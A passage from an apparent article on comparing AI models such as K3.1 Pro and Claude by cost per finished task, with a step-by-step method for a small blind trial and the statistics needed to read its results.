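| Checking and correcting | 20 hours, $1,200 | 15 hours, $900 |
| Tasks finished | 90 | 95 |
| Cost per finished task | $15.56 | $13.68 |

The open model costs half as much to run, but the total cost of the work is 14% higher. Running the open model saves $2 per task, which pays for only two minutes of someone's time.

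In *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*, the columnist 数智奔流 (2026) gave K3.1 Pro five creative tasks and looked at the first result, the revisions, the final state of the work and the share of the subscription used. The five tasks took about a quarter of the monthly allowance, so the subscription would cover about 20 such tasks a month. The columnist didn't give the same tasks to any other model, so the trial can't show whether K3.1 Pro was a good buy.

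Reports of longer jobs also need a comparison. An independent developer showed China Entrepreneur a six-hour session in which K3.1 Pro built a desktop program and fixed three technical problems on its own. Work like this could save a lot of human time, but measuring the savings would require having a second model attempt the same program.

### A small blind trial

People who know which model they are using may judge it by its reputation or by the product around it. SemiAnalysis's staff, for example, say they prefer Claude Fable 5 to K3 partly because of Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code. They give a similar reason for finding GPT-5.2 no better to use than Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests.

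Arena votes are blind, but most visitors don't have to use the answers afterwards. Benchmarks of office work can help a company decide which models to try. On one of them, GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis rated K3.1 Pro at 1846 and Opus 5.5 at 1866. Franzen treats such results as a reason to run a pilot and warns that they don't guarantee how well a model will work in a company's own applications.

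A team can run its own trial in a few weeks. It should prepare the tasks and requirements as for a private test, then do the following:

1. Choose 40 tasks that people on the team really need done. Decide in advance how large a difference would justify switching.
2. Ask one colleague, who will not judge the results, to run both models with the same files, tools and budget. Use a scaffold from neither developer. If the choice is really between two products, run each model in its own product instead.
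3. Have the colleague remove the models' names and other giveaways, toss a coin for each task to decide which result is A and which is B, and keep the key.
4. Let the person who needs the work choose the better result or call a tie.
5. Have that person correct one of the two results until it is usable, and record the time. The colleague should pick which one at random beforehand, with 20 tasks for each model. Correcting both would favour whichever came second, because the person would already know what to fix.
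6. Ask the judges to guess which model produced each result. If they are right much more than half the time, the trial was not really blind.
7. Open the key, count the wins without the ties, and calculate the cost per finished task.

Suppose ten of the 40 tasks are ties. One model then needs to win at least 21 of the other 30 to show a difference, because two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. If people prefer one model 60% of the time, the trial will detect this less than one time in five. A split of 15 to 15 would not establish that the models are equal, because it is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

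Correction times are uncertain too. If they typically vary by 15 minutes from task to task, the margin of error for the difference between the two models' averages is about nine minutes. At $60 an hour, that is $9 per task, far more than the $2 saved on model charges in the example above. A team that finds no clear winner can keep assigning everyday tasks to the two models at random and recording the correction times. With 200 corrected tasks for each model, the margin would fall to about three minutes.
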